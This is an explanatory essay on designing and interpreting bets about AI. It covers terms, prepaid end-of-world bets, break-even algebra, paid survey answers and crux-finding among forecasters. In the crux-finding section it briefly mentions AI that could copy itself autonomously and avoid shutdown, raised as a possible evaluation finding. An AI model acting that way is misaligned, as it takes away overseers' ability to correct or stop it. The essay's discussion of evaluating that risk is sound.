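Keeping a test's questions secret protects it from contamination, but it also stops the public from checking that nobody changed them. To let people check later, the bettors can publish a *hash* of the questions, a short code calculated from the text. When the questions come out, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches, because even a one-word change would produce a different code. A hash cannot show that the questions were fair, so an outsider still has to read them beforehand.

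Independent judges can become unreachable before a bet is settled. When Imagen 3 seemed to meet the bet's conditions in late 2024, Alexander tried to contact Chen and got no answer. He could wait for the deadline because Gwern was still available to judge. A bet that lasts 27 years, like Kurzweil's, needs rules for replacing everyone involved, including the bettors.

Outside judges seem most valuable when the milestone depends on taste. Caplan graded his own exam bet without visible bias, but Alexander, who was also trying to be fair, saw a farmer in an image where none of Surge's raters did. A milestone defined by an exact number takes less judgement to settle, although the bettors still have to agree on the source of the number.

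Stating the purpose of each rule helps when circumstances change. Traders in the Olympiad market could argue over the open-source rule and the end-of-year deadline partly because Christiano and Yudkowsky had never agreed on what those conditions were for. With a sentence of explanation for each rule, traders would have known whether it was essential to the forecast or had been carried over from someone else's competition.

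### Rewriting a vague claim

Take the claim "The AI boom will end in a crash." It has no date, and it does not specify who would lose money or how much. The person who makes it should first describe what she expects to see. Suppose she expects investors to decide that AI companies are worth far less than they had thought. Share prices measure that more directly than revenue does. She and her opponent might agree on these terms:

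> On the day they sign, the parties name ten listed companies that they both regard as AI companies, and imagine putting $100 into each. The pessimist wins if, on 20 trading days in a row before the end of 2028, this basket closes at less than half of its highest closing value since signing, and a named index of the whole stock market falls by less than half as much in percentage terms between the same dates. Otherwise the optimist wins. Both parties use closing prices adjusted for dividends and share splits. If another company buys one of the ten, the parties divide its value equally among the rest. A named outsider settles any disagreement within 30 days, and a named substitute takes over if the outsider is unavailable.

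The 20-day rule excludes a brief panic, and the comparison with the whole market excludes a general slump. When the basket falls 60%, the pessimist can win if the market falls 20%, but not if it falls 35%.

The parties should test the terms on awkward cases before they sign. If the basket triples from $1,000 to $3,000 and then falls to $1,400, the pessimist wins, even though someone who bought on the day of the bet would still be 40% ahead. An optimist who only meant to deny that early investors would lose money should insist on measuring the fall from the starting value. If the basket loses 45% and stays there for two years, the pessimist loses, even if everyone has become gloomy.

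These terms still use the share prices of listed companies as a proxy for a crash. Some large companies that sell AI earn most of their money from other things, so their shares could keep their value while dozens of AI start-ups went bankrupt. The terms leave out unlisted companies because their shares may go a year or more without trading at a public price. Someone who expects the crash to hit start-ups first should either ask for better odds on this bet or make a separate one on start-ups, judged by an outsider who can see their accounts.

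## How can anyone bet on the end of the world?

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone has to pay if she is wrong but can't collect if she is right, because, unlike after a stock-market crash, nobody will be left to settle the bet. Better odds don't help, because even a huge payout would be worthless once everyone is dead.

A prepaid bet avoids this because the optimist pays first, so the pessimist gets to use the money even if the world later ends.

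### Caplan and Yudkowsky's terms

Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human interests ends the world before 1 January 2030.

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which Caplan published. Under them, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky can't avoid paying by arguing that everyone lives in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving everyone. If Caplan dies, his heirs collect, and if Yudkowsky dies, his main heir owes the money, provided the inheritance was worth more than $200. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

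This makes the bet very hard for the pessimist to win. A reader, Mark Bahner, pointed out that even a nuclear war started by an AI would not count unless it killed everyone.

### The pessimist's break-even probability

Suppose the pessimist receives X now and has to repay R, in today's prices, after T years if the world survives. Her real discount rate d is the yearly return above inflation at which she is indifferent between having money now and having it later. Repaying R in T years therefore costs her R/(1 + d)^T in today's terms. If she gives doom a probability p, she expects to repay with probability 1 − p, and she should accept if

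X > (1 − p)R / (1 + d)^T, which rearranges to p > 1 − X(1 + d)^T / R.

The right-hand side is her break-even probability. The 2017 bet runs for almost 13 years, long enough for $100 to grow to about $188 at 5% a year. Her break-even probability is therefore 1 − 188/200, or about 6%.

The break-even probability is very sensitive to the discount rate. At 5.5%, $100 grows to $200 by the deadline and the break-even probability falls to zero, so anyone with a higher discount rate should take the $100 even if she is certain that the world will survive. Caplan described his own side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

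Yudkowsky's acceptance is even weaker evidence of his beliefs than the 6% suggests. He explained in a comment that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. So he asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, hoping to exploit this "amazing bet-winning ability". This was at least partly a joke, and he stressed that it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

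The 2017 bet also doesn't separate timelines from danger. Caplan wins if AI turns out to be safe, but also if dangerous AI doesn't arrive until 2031. An older bet does separate them. A commenter who posts as entirelyuseless recalled paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. If nobody ever builds one, Yudkowsky keeps the $10. This bet is a much better test of whether such an AI would be fatal, but it has no deadline, so it could stay open for the rest of both men's lives.

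### The optimist's break-even probability

The optimist has a different worry, which is that the world survives and the pessimist doesn't pay. Let q be his own probability of doom and s the chance of repayment if the world survives. He should accept if

(1 − q)s > X(1 + d)^T / R.

If Caplan gives doom no chance at all, he needs to be 94% sure of repayment to break even on the 2017 bet at a 5% discount rate, but only about 65% sure at 2%. Ted Sanders, another commenter, thought the bet's value to Caplan depended most on whether both men or their estates would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle.

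Bettors sometimes forget their bets. In Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten*, a blogger hears from a man who thinks he owes the blogger a bottle of wine. Years earlier, they had bet on whether a nuclear exchange would happen within about ten years. The blogger thanked him and remarked that a surprising number of people had reneged on such bets. The blogger then noticed a clause that cancelled the bet if neither man remembered it within two weeks of the due date, so the loser owed him nothing.

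A sincere pessimist may also be an unusually bad debtor, because the more certain she is that the world will end, the less reason she has to save for the repayment. One of Caplan's readers suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his devotion to the theory he was betting on.

### Colbourn's bet with Grilo

Greg Colbourn has made larger bets of the same kind. He invests in start-ups and cryptocurrency, and he supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. In one of them, in 2024, he took €10,000 from Vasco Grilo, a donor in the effective altruism movement. Grilo published the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024).

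Grilo sent the €10,000 directly to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must transfer €20,000, adjusted for American inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice. The payment is due in January 2028. If Grilo has died by then, the money goes to the last organisation he named, which at the time was The Humane League, an animal charity.

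The two men's probabilities are very far apart. Colbourn had said that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. He put the chance that doom would come during the bet, so that he wouldn't have to repay, at about 50%. Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction was one in ten million per year over the next decade.

Grilo calculated that his investments might earn 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 by the deadline. To break even, he needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the €20,000. He expected 90%, based on what he knew about Colbourn. Most of his past donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think that helping farmed animals did more good. He saw the bet as a way to increase his donations to that cause by about $8,700.

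At the same 5% discount rate, Colbourn's break-even probability is 40%, so he should have been willing to accept the bet at 50%. Grilo thought Colbourn expected to lose slightly, because a sure €10,000 and a 50% chance of repaying €20,000 cancel out and Colbourn's probability was a little under half. But that calculation doesn't discount the repayment, which was nearly four years away.

With these beliefs, both men would have expected to gain from any repayment between about €13,300 and €23,900. They chose €20,000, which was nearer to Colbourn's limit than to Grilo's.

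### Caplan's second bet

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Colbourn had also accepted the terms of the Yudkowsky bet, with larger sums. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. According to Caplan, nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since 2017.

The post went up on Caplan's blog on 21 April 2026, less than four years before the deadline. At 5% a year, $250 grows to only about $299 in that time, so the pessimist's break-even probability is about 40%, compared with 6% in 2017. Caplan was delighted to double his money so much faster. He added that pessimists should also think their side of the bet had improved, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected.

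| Bet | Paid now | Repaid if humanity survives | Deadline | Pessimist's break-even at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, January 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, April 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | 40% |

All three bets were still open in December 2026.

### Why not just take out a loan?

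The economist Scott Sumner thought the bet was just a loan, unless its purpose was to put two prominent people's predictions on record. "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" he asked under Caplan's 2017 post. Like the bet, an ordinary loan gives the borrower money now and becomes void, in practice, if everyone dies.

The algebra supports him. If the pessimist borrows X at a real interest rate i, she will owe X(1 + i)^T if the world survives and nothing if it ends. Under the bet she will owe R if the world survives and nothing if it ends. The bet is therefore better for her only if

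R < X(1 + i)^T.

However high her probability of doom, she should take the cheaper offer. The 2017 bet is equivalent to a loan at 5.5% above inflation, which is quite reasonable for unsecured credit. Colbourn's bets with Grilo and Caplan are equivalent to loans at about 21% above inflation.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, argued that Colbourn had made a bad bet even if he was right about AI, because he could instead have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Another person had suggested borrowing against his house. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because his only income was a small, irregular amount from renting out a property. He had already tried and failed to get a mortgage. He said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency, but he would pay about 10% interest, perhaps rising above 15%, and might lose his collateral.

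This does not quite make the bet a good way to raise money. Even at 15% interest for the whole period, Colbourn would owe about €16,700 on a €10,000 loan, whereas he will owe Grilo about €22,300 if inflation averages 3%. However, Grilo asked for no collateral, and unsecured loans normally cost more.

Grilo replied that cheaper loans are a reason to take those first, not a reason to refuse the bet. Someone who wants as much money as possible before the end should borrow from the bank until the next loan would be as expensive as the bet, and then take both. That is correct for someone who really wants that much money, but it means onlookers need to know what other loans the bettor has taken before they can infer much about her beliefs from the bet.

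### Money that the pessimist can't spend

The loan objection assumes that the pessimist can spend the money she receives. But an honest pessimist also has to be able to repay it, which creates a problem that Yudkowsky raised in an online exchange with Colbourn.

Suppose she has €20,000 in savings and wants to give €10,000 to a campaign. She could simply give away half her savings. Or she could accept a prepaid bet, give away the optimist's €10,000 and keep her own €20,000 untouched so that she can repay him. If the world ends, the campaign has received €10,000 either way. If it survives, and money she has invested has grown by a factor G after inflation, she has

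10,000 × G without the bet, and 20,000 × G − 20,000 with it.

The bet leaves her richer only if G is greater than 2, so she has to expect her investments to more than double. Again, it does not matter how likely she thinks doom is.

Colbourn did expect this, saying that his high-risk investments would more than double by the deadline if humanity survived, since he needed only one in ten of his start-ups to do extremely well, or cryptocurrency to double again. That may be a good reason for him to take the bet, but it makes the bet a leveraged investment in start-ups and cryptocurrency. A reader of Grilo's post had made the same point, that such a bettor is betting on high returns, "not really on doom".

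The objection is weaker if the pessimist's wealth is hard to spend. Colbourn said he could sell his rental house in the worst case. A bet lets someone like him spend money now and sell the house only if the world survives. A pessimist could also spend everything and repay the bet from later wages. One suggestion is to let her pay a year after the deadline, so she has time to earn the money after she loses.

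But this transfers the risk to the optimist. Colbourn had told one commenter that only "an immoral sociopath" would ignore the disgrace of not paying. Another reader disagreed, arguing that it would be irrational to trust someone who sincerely expected the end within four years, because such a person would care little about their reputation and might think spending the money on preventing doom mattered more than repaying it. Colbourn replied that burning the commons for short-term gain was how humanity had got into this mess. Colbourn's altruistic motives reassured Grilo, who also expected the risk to look much the same in 2027, giving Colbourn no new reason to keep the money.

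Colbourn looked for ways to guarantee larger bets and found none that he liked. He had heard that a contract using his house as collateral would probably be unenforceable. Escrow would require a trusted third party to hold the money until the deadline. An automatic contract on a blockchain would have to hold far more cryptocurrency than he owed, in case its price fell. The pessimist wants to use her own wealth before the world ends, but the arrangements that make repayment most certain also do the most to prevent her from doing so.

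### Should pessimists borrow heavily?

Caplan ended his 2026 announcement by taunting AI "doomers". He wrote that he had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last few years, which he thought anyone who took this pessimism seriously would obviously do.

His conclusion does not follow for most pessimists. Suppose a dollar of spending is worth the same to someone now as it will be in four years, if she is alive. Borrowing a dollar at a real interest rate i is then worthwhile if

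p > 1 − 1/(1 + i)⁴.

At 5% interest, the bet is worth taking only if she thinks the chance of doom within the four years is at least 18%. At 20% interest, which is closer to the cost of a large unsecured debt, she needs to think it is at least 52%. Even a very pessimistic person can fall short of both figures. If she thinks humanity has a 90% chance of dying out over the next 30 years, with the risk spread evenly, she puts the chance of it happening in the next four years at only 12%.

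The formula also applies only to the first few dollars. As she borrows more, each extra dollar brings her less pleasure, and repaying it would hurt more if the world survives. Someone who gives doom a 50% chance has a good reason to save less for retirement, and perhaps to take a long holiday on credit, but not to accept a 50% chance of bankruptcy.

And many pessimists would rather try to prevent the catastrophe than spend the last years enjoying themselves, and large debts could force them to leave badly paid work on AI safety. Colbourn, one of the people Caplan was teasing, accepted Grilo's bet to raise money for a campaign. He already had a loan against his cryptocurrency and had tried to get a mortgage, so he had come closer to following Caplan's advice than Caplan seems to have known.

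Caplan does have a point about people who say doom is nearly certain within a few years. If they can borrow cheaply but keep saving for retirement and can't explain why, it's reasonable to wonder how literally they mean it. But habit, family obligations and fear of debt also affect how people manage their money. During the Cold War, plenty of people thought nuclear war was likely and kept paying into their pensions.

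### What a small stake signals

One of Caplan's commenters, Silas Barta, objected in 2017 that the sums were trivial compared with the bettors' incomes over the period. A person could easily pay $100 to make a point, whatever she believed.

Colbourn told Grilo's readers that a smaller bet would not have had the same impact, since Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one, and that he would go up to $250,000. He said his main motive was to show how serious he was, and he would count it as a win if the attention the bet was getting persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. He would have preferred to bet against an "e/acc", or effective accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, because that would send a clearer message than a bet with a fellow effective altruist.

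Publicity changes the break-even probability. If the pessimist values it at V, she should accept when

p > 1 − (X + V)(1 + d)^T / R.

If Colbourn valued the attention at €5,000, his break-even probability against Grilo would fall from 40% to about 10%. He also said that $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. Someone who believes that and has no other way to raise the money might accept the bet even if they were certain that humanity would survive until 2028.

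A critic in the comments thought it was slightly bad for people to make bets that lose money on average, present them as a test of beliefs and hope to recover the loss through publicity for their cause, because this makes other bets harder to interpret. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. His openness about his motives also answers part of the complaint, since anyone who reads his comments can see that the odds aren't a precise measure of what he believes. His stated 50% is much better evidence of his beliefs.

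### Only the optimist can be seen to win

Prepayment lets a pessimist like Colbourn benefit from being right, but he can't gain credit for it, because nobody will be alive to adjust anyone's reputation. If humanity survives until 2028, Grilo will gain log₂(1/0.5), or one bit, of credit over Colbourn, because Grilo gave survival a probability of about 100% and Colbourn gave it about 50%. Christiano and Yudkowsky had run into the same problem when they tried to bet on whether world output would double over four years before it doubled in a single year.

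Any list of settled extinction bets will therefore show that the optimists won them all. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction in each of the next five decades, and people make a prepaid bet at the start of each one. The chance that humanity survives all five decades is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anyone alive afterwards will see that the optimists won all five bets, the same record they would see if the risk had been zero.

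It is hard to say whether the survivors should count their survival as evidence. By the usual rule, survival was three times as likely if there was no risk, so it favours the optimists by a likelihood ratio of about 3. Some people object that nobody could have observed the other result, so survivors should learn less from surviving, or nothing at all. On either view, onlookers can learn very little from the number of wins unless they also know what probability each pessimist gave.

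### Repeated short contracts

One alternative is a series of shorter bets, like the two-year contracts that Besiroglu and Barnett offered for their seven milestones.

To bet on extinction, the optimist could pay the pessimist $100 each January and get back a little more each December. If the pessimist has a 5% discount rate and sees a 10% chance of extinction that year, she should agree to repay up to $105/0.9, or about $117. If she raises her estimate to 20% the following year, her limit will rise to about $131. The prices would show how her beliefs changed, and the optimist would never risk more than one year's payment.

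This still works like a loan, so a cheaper one would be better for her. She also has to persuade somebody to renew it. The optimist may decline if the world starts to look dangerous, which is when she would most want the money.

Colbourn made a deal in 2025 that goes part of the way. A donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each instalment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive when it is due, so a catastrophe could release him from the debt without killing everyone. Because he pays in two instalments, the donor needed to trust him with the full sum for only about 16 months. The implied interest rate is again about 21% above inflation. Colbourn and the donor wrote the deal up as a conditional gift, hoping it would be easier to enforce than a bet.

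### Betting on warning signs

Bettors can also choose an event that would probably happen before a catastrophe, such as a rise in unemployment, while there is still time to collect. According to the list of later posts under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo bet the forecaster David Manheim $2,000 in September 2025 that American unemployment in 2027 would be lower than 8%.

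MacAskill's much larger bet on rapid American growth, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), works similarly. His side can collect as soon as the growth happens, and his opponents can collect after 2033 if it doesn't. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky would even pay the pessimistic side after a collapse, if both men survived it. But high unemployment or rapid growth would mainly show that AI had become powerful, not that it was about to kill anyone, and the growth might make people much better off.

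Deaths caused by AI are a closer measure. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* proposes prediction markets on them as a substitute for markets on extinction. Traders who bet on extinction can never collect, so the price should stay close to zero even if they are frightened. Markets on smaller numbers of deaths can pay both sides, and their prices would show how quickly the probability falls as the number of deaths rises. But somebody has to decide which deaths AI caused. A reader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen, and McDuck had no complete set of rules for such cases.

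Financial markets offer another way to bet. *You can't really bet on doom* gives some credit to Tyler Cowen's advice that pessimists should short some markets, which means betting that prices will fall, or "go long volatility", which means buying contracts that gain value when prices swing sharply. If AI causes serious trouble gradually, the companies that build it will probably suffer too. But the timing has to be right. If AI companies' shares triple before the trouble starts, someone who has shorted them may run out of money.

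None of these bets helps a pessimist who expects no warning. Suppose she thinks that an AI disaster killing 10,000 people is 12% likely in the next five years if AI will eventually destroy humanity, and 10% likely if it won't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so such a disaster would barely support her view. A pessimist who expects smaller disasters to come first might put those probabilities at 60% and 10%, which makes the ratio 6 and the bet well worth making.

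### Betting on protective policies

In 2026 a forum user proposed that pessimists bet that governments *will* restrict AI, for example through an American moratorium on new data centres, a federal safety law or an agreement with China. If the policy passes, the pessimist wins money and is more likely to live long enough to use it. If it fails, she loses money that she would probably have had less time to spend.

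Suppose she gives a moratorium a 20% chance, and thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with one and a 45% chance without. She has some savings that she plans to spend only in the distant future. A contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to her. A dollar that she simply keeps is worth

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.54.

She should therefore pay up to 0.18/0.54, or about 33 cents, for a contract that she thinks has a 20% chance of paying. An optimist who also gives the moratorium a 20% chance, but thinks humanity is safe either way, should be happy to sell the contract for anything above 20 cents. Both can expect to gain from the trade because they disagree about the risk of doom.

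This design is ingenious, but it depends on what she would otherwise do with the money. If she would spend it now, a dollar is worth a full dollar to her, so she should pay at most 18 cents for the contract, and she and the optimist cannot agree on a price. A critic made the related point that money staked on a moratorium can't be used to campaign for one.

Another reader doubted that money would be most valuable after a good policy passes. For someone who wants to spend money on reducing the risk, it might be most useful if a policy narrowly failed or was only fairly good. If the policy was excellent, there would be less left to do, and if nothing came close to passing, it might be too late to help. The proposer answered that he meant money for ordinary personal spending. A moratorium might also pass because an accident had terrified the public, so its passage could mean that the danger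 had grown.

The bet would also be harder for onlookers to interpret. If enough pessimists paid 30 cents for a contract they thought was worth 20 cents, the price would overstate the chance of a moratorium. To work out the pessimists' probability of doom from that price, an onlooker would need to know how likely they thought the moratorium was, how much safer they thought it would make the world, and when they planned to spend the money.

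## Do bets expose what people really disagree about?

A bet exposes a disagreement only if the bettors act on what they believe and the event bears on their larger dispute. Surveys of American voters give some evidence on whether money makes people more candid, and two studies of forecasters give some on how much people can learn about long-term risk from near-term events.

### Paying people to be right

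Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment fell while Barack Obama was president. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people believe these answers by paying some participants for correct ones.

The researchers ran two experiments, with questions about the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some correct answers favoured Democrats and others favoured Republicans. In each experiment, a control group answered as in an ordinary survey. Other participants in the first experiment got a lottery entry for each correct answer, worth about 17 cents on average. In the second experiment, they got between 10 cents and $1 per correct answer. The researchers put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the average Democrat with the average Republican.

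*Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reports that the lottery cut the gap between the parties from 12% of the scale to 5%, and direct payment cut it from 15% to 6%. At $1 per answer, the gap shrank by 80%. Many people also knew very little. Respondents chose "don't know" 15% of the time when it earned them nothing, and 46% of the time when it earned a smaller payment than a correct answer.

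Advocates of betting welcomed an early version of the study. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) presented it as evidence that people do not believe their partisan answers. Caplan, in Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, was delighted. He had long argued that weak incentives make people irrational about politics, but the size of the effects still surprised him.

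### What the payments changed

The main difficulty, Bullock and Lenz explain, is that payment can affect people's answers in two ways, which the experiments could not separate. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell under Obama may say it rose, to support his party, and payment can make him more honest. Another who doesn't know may think of a few bad news stories and conclude that it rose, and payment can make him more careful.

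Some people do answer insincerely. Bullock and Lenz describe a survey that showed people photographs of two crowds and asked which was larger. The photographs came from the inaugurations of Obama and Donald Trump. Obama's crowd was obviously bigger, so a wrong answer is hard to explain as an honest mistake. About 15% of Trump voters chose the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters.

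But later research suggests that money usually has a smaller effect than the 2015 experiments found. Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies with 242 questions and attributed about a quarter of the partisan bias in survey answers to cheerleading (PoliSciData, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*). Payment was among the more effective of the studies' methods for encouraging candour, but it removed only about a third of the gap on average.

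On some subjects, financial stakes removed almost none of the partisan disagreement. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, found that insincerity exaggerated the differences between the parties. But in a follow-up survey about COVID-19, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, the differences persisted when wrong answers cost people money. After the 2024 election, Democrats and Republicans abruptly swapped opinions of the economy. Graham similarly attributed the swap to people's judgement rather than exaggeration, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*.

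Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, raise an objection that matters more for bets, which is that people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for a loyalty they already have. If defending one claim would cost them money, they drop it and keep the loyalty. Their paid answer may be more accurate, but it reveals less about what guides their behaviour. An AI sceptic could similarly refuse to bet against a machine winning gold at the Olympiad and remain a sceptic for some other reason. He would not be a hypocrite, since his scepticism may never have depended on the Olympiad.

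The survey participants also differed from people who bet on AI. They were anonymous, answered within strict time limits, and earned at most a dollar for facts that somebody could look up. Christiano, Barnett and Marcus volunteered to put their names to forecasts whose outcomes nobody yet knew. People willing to do that probably already believe most of what they say. If stakes make people more candid, the effect should be largest for those who make confident claims and never bet, but they can decline to take part.

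### Why an honest bettor can still mislead

A bettor can be entirely sincere and still accept or refuse odds for reasons that have little to do with the event. One reason is risk aversion. Suppose each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, a common assumption in economics. If she has wealth w and considers an even-money bet of B, she should accept only if her probability of winning is at least

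ln(w / (w − B)) / ln((w + B) / (w − B)).

A bettor with $40,000 in savings needs a 51% chance of winning to bet $1,000, a 56% chance to bet $10,000 and a 71% chance to bet $30,000. An opponent with the same savings needs the same confidence in the opposite outcome. The two would therefore not bet $30,000 unless their probabilities differed by more than 40 percentage points. If they didn't bet, an onlooker might wrongly conclude that they agreed.

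Publicity has the opposite effect on small bets. If she values the attention at $50 whether she wins or loses, her break-even probability for an even-money bet falls to 25% at a stake of $100, but only to 47.5% at $1,000. A $1,000 bet would therefore reveal her belief better than a much smaller or much larger one. But the right stake depends on the bettor's wealth, and even $500,000 was too little for Musk.

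She may also worry that her opponent knows something she doesn't. Suppose she gives a milestone a 60% chance, and a stranger offers to bet against it at even money. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that he works at the laboratory and already knows the result, in which case he would bet against the milestone only if it was going to fail. Otherwise he would be equally likely to take either side. He would then make this offer 40% of the time if the milestone was going to succeed and 60% of the time if it was going to fail, so after hearing the offer she should lower her probability to

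(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 50%.

She now expects to gain nothing and may as well refuse, although she was sincere about the 60%. Employees of AI companies often see results before the public does, so anyone who bets on AI with strangers has reason to worry that the other side knows more.

Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided most of these problems by publishing probabilities without staking money. But someone who publishes an insincere probability risks only their reputation, and only if somebody remembers to check.

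### What would a gold medal say about takeoff?

Two candid bettors may still choose an event that is not a crux, meaning that its result should hardly change either one's mind about the larger dispute. A person works out how far to update by multiplying her odds by the likelihood ratio of the result.

Suppose she gives a hard takeoff a 30% chance, or odds of 3:7. She thinks an AI has a 12% chance of winning Olympiad gold by some date if a hard takeoff is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for a gold medal is 12/10, or 1.2. If an AI wins gold by then, her odds become 3.6:7, a probability of about 34%. If no AI does, the likelihood ratio is 88/90, and her probability should fall to about 29.5%.

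In this example, the gold medal is a big surprise, because she gave it only a 10.6% chance overall. It would embarrass a forecaster who had called it impossible, and it might change her mind about how soon machines will do original mathematics. But it tells her little about takeoff, because it would have been nearly as surprising in either case. People easily confuse the two, since a shocking result feels as though it ought to change everything. (Christiano had planned to go from 30% to 50%, which requires a ratio of 2.3.)

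A better test would be an event that she thinks has a 60% chance of happening if a hard takeoff is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. If it happened, the likelihood ratio of 6 would raise her probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 72%.

The two bettors may also disagree about the ratio. One might think gold six times as likely before a hard takeoff, while the other thinks it has nothing to do with takeoff. They can agree on the terms, the odds and the result, and still disagree about what the loser should believe. They could reduce this problem by publishing, along with the bet, how likely each thinks the milestone is under both views. Christiano came close when he announced how gold would change his forecasts, but few other AI bettors have done anything similar. Barnett brought his timelines forward by more than 20 years while he was losing his bet, but mostly for reasons other than the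 milestones.

### Eight weeks of looking for a crux

The most systematic attempt to find cruxes about AI risk took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in effective altruism.

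Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The researchers asked them to suggest questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would on average change each group's estimate of the risk as much as possible.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments were not why their estimates changed. One of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

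This was partly unavoidable. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the parties would already disagree less. A sceptic can name an event that would greatly raise his estimate of the risk, but he must think that event unlikely. Suppose he puts the risk at 0.12%, and the event would raise his estimate to 10%. His present estimate has to be the average of what he would believe if the event happened and if it didn't, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. He can therefore give the event at most a 1.2% chance, because 1.2% of 10% is already 0.12%.

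The 5% figure averages over all the possible answers, including unlikely ones that would matter a great deal, so something could still happen by 2030 that would move either side substantially. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would affect them. The concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such finding.

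The results suggest that most bets on AI milestones would reveal little about the underlying disagreement. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes, although people often argue about them. The two groups also had little reason to bet on whether powerful AI would arrive, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

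The groups had fairly similar fears about the very long run. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing over centuries, which a bet settled by 2030 would do little to test.

This was a small study with hand-picked participants and a new way of measuring cruxes, so the 5% doesn't establish a limit on what any question could do. The institute invited readers to find better ones. It also thought the groups had understood each other's arguments well. But a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first point on the concerned group's list, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If the participants had discussed that point more,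 they might have found a better question about it.

Numbers alone may also hide the reasons for a disagreement. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that prominent forecasts about AI often come without the model of the world behind them, though it rates this project best in that respect. Two people can both give a milestone a 5% chance, one because she thinks the technology is far off and the other because he thinks governments will ban it. They would have nothing to bet on, and comparing their numbers would not show them that their reasons differ.

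### The price of five metals

The best-known public bet on a large question shows how misleading a single result can be. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would not become scarcer as the population grew. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay him if they cost less.

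World population rose by more than 800 million in those ten years, but the metals became much cheaper. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon's admirers have cited the bet ever since as proof that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity.

*Luck or skill?* (2010), by the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski, found that Ehrlich's side would have won the bet in more than 60% of the ten-year windows since 1900. Simon had picked a good time to bet, for reasons that had little to do with population. Metal prices were high in 1980, a recession followed, and in 1985 an international cartel that had been supporting the price of tin collapsed.

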